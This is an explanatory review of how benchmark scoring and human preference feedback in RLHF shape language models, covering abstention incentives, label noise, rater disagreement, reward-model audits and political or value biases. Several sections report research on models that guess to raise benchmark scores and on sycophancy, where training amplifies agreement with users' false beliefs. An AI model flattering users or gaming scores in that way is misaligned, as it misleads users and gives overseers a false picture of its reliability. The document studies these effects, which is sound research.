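If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. At 10% confidence, the expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave little. A developer that picks models by accuracy on SimpleQA would choose OpenAI's o4-mini (20.6%) over GPT-5-mini (16.0%), even though o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%.

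If each wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam.

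They tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models and a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | One point off per error, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
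| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer guided by the leaderboard would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check helped every model. The middle column makes the method look slightly better than it is, because when errors carried no penalty, the researchers changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which means they would have scored higher by never answering.

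The experiment shows that open rubrics give developers a reason to adopt such a check, but nobody trained a model under those rubrics to test whether it would hallucinate less. A direct test would compare two models trained identically, except that one earns credit for abstaining.

More careful fact-checking would not fix this incentive, because the grader in the argument already makes no mistakes. It could matter, though, when raters compare answers. Suppose a model's guess is right 30% of the time, and a rater compares it with "I don't know". A rater who checks the facts could prefer "I don't know" in the 70% of cases where the guess is wrong, which would teach the model to abstain. A rater who can't tell whether the guess is right may well prefer it every time, since it looks more useful. Feedback accuracy could therefore affect how readily a model abstains, even if it adds nothing to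 what the model knows.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Predicting the effect of such mistakes takes two formulas. The first is the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use to turn raters' choices into one score r per answer. If raters prefer A to B with probability p, the fitted scores satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p))

If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero.

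The other formula describes the model that reinforcement learning aims for, given the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

tuned probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity.) Putting the formulas together, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by the raters' odds, p/(1 − p), raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 that is the tenth power, so a small majority among raters becomes a large one in the output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, experimented with β at 1, 0.5 and 0.1. For a model that starts out giving A and B equally often, the formulas predict:

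| Raters preferring A | Reward gap | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 68% | 0.75 | 68% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

These results are limits rather than forecasts because they assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them exactly, and training that reaches its optimum. Real training falls short on all three, but an algorithm that got closer to the optimum would make the output more lopsided. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak, the distribution that maximizes the training objective is itself concentrated, and that the common alternative form of the penalty does not prevent this.

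### Random and systematic error

Imagine that a careless rater, or a faulty database, flips 20% of the labels at random. Where raters would have preferred A with probability 0.80, the data now show

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Flipping a share ε of labels multiplies the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A 68% of the time instead of 80%. At β = 0.1, the difference nearly disappears because the model gives A more than 99.9% of the time with or without the flipped labels.

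Randomly flipped preference labels do more harm when data are scarce, because a weaker signal is harder to distinguish from chance. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyses DPO on labels flipped at a known rate ε and finds that the flips multiply the error by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%. In the paper's experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ordinary DPO got worse at high noise levels, while a version that corrected for the flip rate degraded less.

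When rating errors always point the same way, collecting more labels under the same conditions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fraction f of the judgements come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of preferring A by d, the pooled preference for A rises by f × d. In one of their examples, stress raises that chance by 15 percentage points in a fifth of judgements, which moves the pooled preference from 0.50 to 0.53. The reward gap then goes from zero to 0.12, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model gives A rather than B 77% of the time.

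Hiring more raters may not even give that precision if they share an employer, a schedule and exposure to distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters, in clusters of 200 whose judgements have a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the shift but makes it harder to detect. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal the shift either, since raters under the same strain will agree.

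Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will come to favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings, and that this preference will grow with exposure to distressing material. All of their numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain alters preference labels. Only companies with records of individual raters can test these predictions. Outsiders can test whether models trained under different conditions differ most on prompts about distress and least on neutral ones, although a developer that wanted a warm chatbot could deliberately produce the same pattern. Label patterns that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

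Ordinary carelessness about facts is rarely random in the required sense, because a rater who misses an error still has a preference, which is then based on something else about the answer. In the penicillin example, the plain answer correctly names London and the friendlier one names Oxford. Suppose raters prefer the London answer 80% of the time when they check the facts, but only 30% of the time when they don't, because the Oxford answer is nicer to read. If 70% of judgements involve a check, raters prefer the London answer 65% of the time overall. If only 30% do, they prefer it 45% of the time, and a model that started at an even split would give it about 12% of the time after training at β = 0.1. Most judgements favour the Oxford answer whenever fewer than 40% involve a check.

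In theory, the damage from noisy feedback therefore depends on the kind of error. Flipping labels at random in an experiment should do little damage until the flip rate is high. Making raters hurry, or rewarding false answers that are written in an attractive style, should do more damage for the same number of wrong labels.

### When raters disagree

Composition enters the formulas in the same way as systematic error, although no rater has made a mistake. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A with probability 0.8 and the other 30% prefer it with probability 0.2. The pooled preference is

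0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

so the reward gap is 0.49, and at β = 0.1 a model that started at an even split gives A about 99% of the time. The minority supplied 30% of the feedback, and its preferred answer all but disappears.

Changing the mix of raters would affect some questions much more than others. If the first group's share drops from 90% to 70%, the model still gives A at least 99% of the time. If it drops from 55% to 45%, the pooled preference falls from 0.53 to 0.47, and the model gives A 23% of the time instead of 77%. Recruiting more representative raters should therefore make a large difference on questions where the pool is nearly balanced, and very little where the same side keeps a clear majority. Training models on the same questions with different mixes of raters would test this.

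Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fitted to several groups learns the average of their preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gave. They also derive a lower bound on the mismatch between the shared reward and each group's own. The bound is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and smaller for groups that gave a larger share of the feedback. In the example, the pooled preference of 0.62 is 18 points from the majority's and 42 points from the minority's. In their own demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text, and the tuned model wrote very positive text and ignored length. They propose learning a separate reward for each group and training for whichever group is worst off, which protects minorities but gives a very small group as much influence as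 a large one.

Xiao and colleagues use the formula for the tuned model to show that even a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. The output matches the raters' shares only if β = 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. If the starting model gives A just 10% of the time and raters prefer it 62% of the time, the tuned model gives A about 15% of the time at β = 1 and about 94% of the time at β = 0.1. A strong penalty (high β) keeps the output close to the starting model, while a weak one pushes it toward the answer most raters prefer. They call the extreme case preference collapse. The tuned model will also never give an answer that the starting model never gives, whatever raters think of it.

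Xiao and colleagues found very lopsided starting probabilities in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt, one usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is limited evidence about opinions because longer texts have far lower probabilities than short ones, as they note, and a model can express one opinion in countless wordings. A better test would add up the probabilities of all answers that take the same position. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output. By their measure, it brought the tuned models' preferences 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's. Even if it worked perfectly, the output would match only the preferences of the people who gave the feedback.

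When raters compare more than two answers, a reward model can favour one that the majority ranks below another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data omit something that affected the choices, such as who the rater was, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is equivalent to their average win rate against all the others. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but A wins 55% of its comparisons while B wins 72.5%, because everyone prefers B to C. Reinforcement learning would then favour B, but it would have favoured A if C had not been among the answers compared, so the choice of answers to show raters can matter as much as the choice of raters.

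A comparison also records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly they preferred it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this missing information can lower average satisfaction. They assign each person a satisfaction between 0 and 1 for every answer, and define distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a training method achieves. In their model, people more reliably choose the answer they prefer when the difference in satisfaction is larger, and a number k sets how strongly that difference affects their choices.

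For example, suppose 60% of people mildly prefer A (satisfaction of 0.6 with A and 0.4 with B), while 40% strongly prefer B (0 with A and 1 with B). B gives higher average satisfaction, 0.64 against 0.36. At k = 10, people choose so consistently that A wins 53% of comparisons, and a reward model learns to favour the worse answer. At k = 5, people with the mild preference choose B more often, so A's share falls to 44% and the reward model learns to favour B. Some inconsistency is useful here because it shows that the majority's preference is weak.

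With one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least about k/2 for some populations. At k = 10, that means achieving only about a fifth of the possible average satisfaction. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case distortion is at least about k without the penalty for leaving the starting model. With the penalty, it grows at least exponentially in k, and for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare, it is unbounded. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, has a worst-case distortion of about k/2, the lowest possible. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, so they don't measure how badly RLHF serves any real one.

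Nash learning gives everyone the same mixture, so it can still fail a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model vary its answers with the user's group and prove a guarantee of the same size for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method needs to know each user's groups during training and use. Varying answers by group seems harmless for coffee, but on political questions it would mean giving people the answers their group prefers.

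### When training amplifies agreement with the user

Raters may also favour whatever the user already believes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, and it can turn a user's mistake into a hallucination. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which reinforcement learning makes it worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the starting model's answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. Then

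change in agreement rate = a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where a is the share of starting answers that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model agrees 20% of the time to begin with, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.12 higher than every correction, then at β = 0.1 it will agree about 45% of the time after training. If the model knows the facts so well that it never agrees, a is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

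When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards, but when it is weak, a few very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose all corrections have a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2 and the other 10% have a reward of 0.6, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Corrections have the higher average reward, and training at β = 1 lowers agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. At β = 0.1, training raises agreement to 91%, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

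Shapira and colleagues relate the reward to raters' choices. They take all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer and average log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the penalty is strong, training increases agreement when this average is positive. The average can be negative even when raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and training favours corrections. If the choices do not fit the model, the prediction is safe only when the average exceeds the error of the fit.

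To see how often the condition holds, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first reply. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Choosing answers by reward almost guarantees this result, so the 30% to 40% figure is more informative. That figure is less certain as an estimate for real use, because the model was instructed to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those it would write without such instructions.

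Balancing the raters politically would not remove this bias, because the bias favours whichever side the user is on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from raters who share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. If so, sycophancy should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when developers train on their users' ratings, than when someone else judges them. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture, but a developer could by having both prompt writers and other people judge the same answers, and training a separate reward model on each set of judgements.

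## What raters notice, prefer and disagree about

In theory, mistakes that raters share do more harm than random ones. Researchers can look for shared mistakes before training begins by comparing ratings with the facts, the wording of the answers and other people's ratings.

### Errors that raters miss

Confident wording makes false statements harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models received hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some cases, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, marked the texts for seven kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. The table gives the share of texts that each group marked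 as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Instructed tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts contained the most factual errors, but the crowd workers found the fewest in them. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have checked many. They earned 60 pence per pair of texts and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

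The researchers checked 300 texts across five styles (two further styles varied the complexity of the language), so each of their own percentages comes from about 60 texts and could easily be ten points off. Even so, 2.2% is far below any plausible true rate for the assertive texts.

Factual errors that crowd workers do notice may still lower an answer's score only slightly. In another experiment, on 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and a different group give overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in score, and factual errors with a much smaller one. Crowd workers' general impressions also affected their judgements of fact. When the researchers substituted a text written for a different prompt, crowd workers marked it as factually wrong more often, although it was only irrelevant.

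Raters also miss errors when they compare two answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three raters judged each pair of long factual answers, where one answer in the pair contained altered facts. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all comparisons. The experiment with assertive texts suggests that wrong judgements cluster on answers that sound sure.

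Raters produce better labels when they have help with checking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, compared several ways of relabelling answer pairs that people had already verified. People working without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of the pairs with an uncontroversial preference and 76% of the potentially controversial ones. When people had a language model's help and retrieved examples, the figures rose to 93% and 84%. Because the reference labels were also verified by people, these figures measure agreement with a more careful process rather than correctness.

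Labels that researchers treat as correct have similar problems. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed summaries that the original human rater and a language model had labeled differently. They judged that 83% of these summaries in one collection and 73% in another contained a hallucination. The original raters had probably missed some of these, though adjudicators who look for problems may also apply a stricter standard. People also mark errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that people had marked as errors or as propaganda, and judged only 45% of the markings correct.

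How well raters agree depends on the kind of error. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports agreement among crowd workers who had passed a qualification test and looked for mistakes in summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary added unsupported material and only 0.19 on whether it misstated something in the source.

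*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that experts also miss some kinds of error. Domain experts who assessed answers about scholarly work were strict about numbers, tables and mathematics but overlooked invented citations, probably because they did not know this was a common failure and had little time to check references. Replacing crowd workers with specialists would therefore remove only some errors from the feedback, unless someone also told the specialists what to look for.

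### Hedged answers

A rater who can't verify an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for hedges such as "I think it's" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Raters preferred hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They did not reward emphasis, which was slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). Training on such data would teach a model to hedge less, but not to add emphatic phrases.

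Leaving out a hedge is enough to mislead people. In a trivia game from the same work, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

The preference counts don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If models hedge more when they are wrong, raters who reject hedged answers are partly rejecting errors, which is what a developer wants. The bias against hedged answers is also not universal. Most of the experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* preferred an admission of limits to an unreliable attempt, possibly because they had their own research in mind, which crowd workers comparing two answers usually don't.

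### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what raters preferred in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Training can still amplify a mild preference. If a model starts out giving two kinds of answer equally often, training at β = 0.1 on a 56% preference for one kind could make it give that kind about 92% of the time.

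Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters can resist persuasive falsehoods. For each of 266 misconceptions, they had a model write one answer that endorsed it and one that corrected it with an explanation. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery.

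Agreeing with a user is often correct, so preferring agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by having a language model grade how valid users' claims were and how strongly each answer agreed with them. They used three datasets: Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena (where users of a public website vote on answers) and Community Alignment (with raters in five countries).

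| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead of the more agreeable answer on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Same lead on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer had a much larger lead when the user made a valid factual claim than when they made an invalid moral or interpersonal one, so much of the apparent preference for flattery may be a preference for correct answers. That doesn't explain the results from Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement by 23 points when the user was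 wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Their preference for agreement also rose from 8 points when little depended on the claim to 16 when a lot did, while in Anthropic's data it fell from 13 points to 3.

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while Anthropic told its crowd workers to choose as if they had written the requests. The contrast on invalid claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in the instructions to raters, and these differences could also explain the contrast.

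### Who the raters were

Ouyang and colleagues sent the InstructGPT raters a voluntary survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. About 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Since 22% is only four people, one or two departures could have changed the pool noticeably. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

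Later projects recruited more widely and kept better records. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, has scores by 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with their backgrounds and stated preferences. Community Alignment, designed for studying how values differ, used raters living in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Recording who gave each rating lets researchers measure how far people's backgrounds predict their choices, which they could not do with the anonymous votes and crowd work behind many earlier datasets.

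### How much identity and politics explain

Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from studies of offensive posts, not chatbot answers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people. Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of those five posts far better than their race or gender did. Raters found the posts less racist if they were more conservative (a correlation of −0.44) or scored higher on a survey measure of racist beliefs (−0.57). Squaring these correlations shows that politics accounts for 19% of the variation in ratings and racist beliefs for 33%, compared with about 3% for gender. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Their offensiveness ratings averaged 3.85 out of 5 for Black raters and 3.59 for white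 raters.

These correlations use each person's average rating over several posts, which is less noisy than a single rating, so beliefs would predict a single judgement less well. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, much as in an ordinary dataset. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but politics, gender and race showed no significant association. The direction of the associations also depended on the kind of post. Conservative raters gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English, so changing the political mix of a rater pool would shift ratings of these posts and of anti-Black posts in opposite directions.

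Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited separate pools of American raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither. All three pools annotated the same comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Rater identity made a statistically significant difference on identity-related judgements. With so many ratings, even a small difference can be significant, so this finding alone doesn't show how much models trained on different pools would differ.

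The raters in all three pools had passed a screening test. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test. Such examples could have excluded people for holding the views that the study was meant to detect. A developer that selects raters for agreement with its own staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, risks excluding people for their views, whatever the pool's demographics.

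The smallest effects come from a study of fairness. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 raters pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. They used 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most, and collected at least ten new judgements of each. The table compares groups of raters by their odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments.

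| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 |
| Political independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) |
| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Male | Female | 1.01 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 0.85 is a small difference, so knowing a rater's age would barely help predict the answer. If 40% of younger raters accept different treatment, about 36% of older raters do. Two younger raters picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, two older ones 46%, and a younger and an older one 47%.

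The wording of the question had a larger effect than most of these labels. When Lerner and colleagues asked what the average American would think, the age difference reversed, and older raters had 1.27 times the odds of younger ones. A developer could get the opposite age pattern from the same people by asking them to judge on behalf of the public.

Across these studies, demographics only loosely predict opinions. Balancing a pool of raters by age, gender and race would not reliably balance their beliefs, so a developer concerned about viewpoint bias would do better to ask raters about their views directly.

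### Mistakes, values and answers without a settled view

Raters may have no settled view, in addition to making mistakes and holding different values. Researchers can detect this by asking the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined cases in PRISM where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

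They found similar instability in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a more technical wording of the same request. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen out inconsistent raters.

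Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. The less consistent half of the raters scored 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The limits of the scale could explain at least part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. High scores and consistency would then go together even if all raters took equal care.

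Consistency doesn't prove that a disagreement is about values either. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

Some disagreement between raters comes from the texts themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled texts that an earlier group had already labelled. Two crowd workers were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree on texts that had divided the earlier group than on texts it had labelled unanimously. But even on the easier tasks, the crowd workers agreed less with the earlier group than its members did with each other, which suggests that carelessness or lack of training also contributed.

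Giving raters better information is a more direct way to find mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assistance raised raters' agreement with the verified labels by 12 points on the uncontroversial pairs and 8 points on the potentially controversial ones. The gain on the potentially controversial pairs suggests that some apparently subjective disagreement came from missing knowledge, although an assistant can also pull raters towards its own opinion. A cleaner test would be to give raters the relevant facts from a neutral source, ask them again some weeks later, and treat only the differences that persist as differences in values.

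### From ratings to trained models

Differences between groups of raters may not carry over to models trained on their judgements. Lerner and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different groups' fairness judgements. The classifiers behaved differently, but the one trained on a group's judgements did not usually predict that group better than the others did. Some groups, such as people aged 38 or over, were easier to predict regardless of which group's judgements the classifier was trained on.

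A fault in the finished model may also have arisen before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The preference labels for one of the models, Tülu 3, came mainly from another language model, so the study is a better test of preference training in general than of human raters.

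## What audits of reward models show

In RLHF, raters' comparisons affect the language model only through the reward model, so any bias that passes from those comparisons to the finished assistant should appear in the reward model's scores. Researchers look for such bias by comparing the scores of two texts that differ in one respect, such as political leaning or dialect. These audits avoid several problems that arise in testing assistants, which can refuse, evade the question or drift off topic.

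Reward model scores have no fixed scale. Training on comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A gap of 3 points in one reward model may mean less than a gap of 1 in another, and one model's scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

### Paired political statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three open reward models on TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The reward models had been trained on ordinary preference data, and all three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in the larger models, but the models also differed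 in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Preference data mix many goals, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truth, so Fulay and colleagues isolated truth by training new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, and four sets of facts: TruthfulQA, claims checked against Wikipedia, school science questions, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by language models. The training used no raters' preferences between answers, yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher.

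The facts contained very little political material that could have caused this. A keyword search followed by hand-checking found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, including 35 science questions about climate change. The 11 out of 12 result comes from training without this material.

Writing style is another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to penalize the word. The researchers tested this with a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to that of the Pythia models.

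The lean by topic gives only limited support to the idea that left-leaning statements scored higher because they were more accurate on topics where science supports one side. The table gives the overall and topic effects from the researchers' regression. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher, and the two columns use different scales.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
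|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The ordinary reward models leaned furthest left on climate change, as this explanation predicts. The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values, and their lean on climate change ranked near the middle of the 15 topics. Another possible cause is that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one side's statements more convincingly. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause, but suggested that the models may have learned during pretraining which issues are politicized.

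### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the network on preference data. Much of what the language model had learned remains in the network.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had previously classified 263 of the words as either agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, or communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

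Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 negative questions, such as those about the worst thing ever. The differences were of medium size, but they extended to the top of the rankings, which matters most for training. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

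The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions with no post-training. They also reversed the formula for the tuned model to calculate the reward that would turn one language model into another. For any two models, this reward is the log of the ratio between their probabilities, up to a scale and a constant. When the researchers compared a small Gemma with a small Llama this way, and weighted the rewards by how likely the models were to use each word, "Freedom" ranked highest among about 85,500 vocabulary items and "Love" ranked second lowest. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

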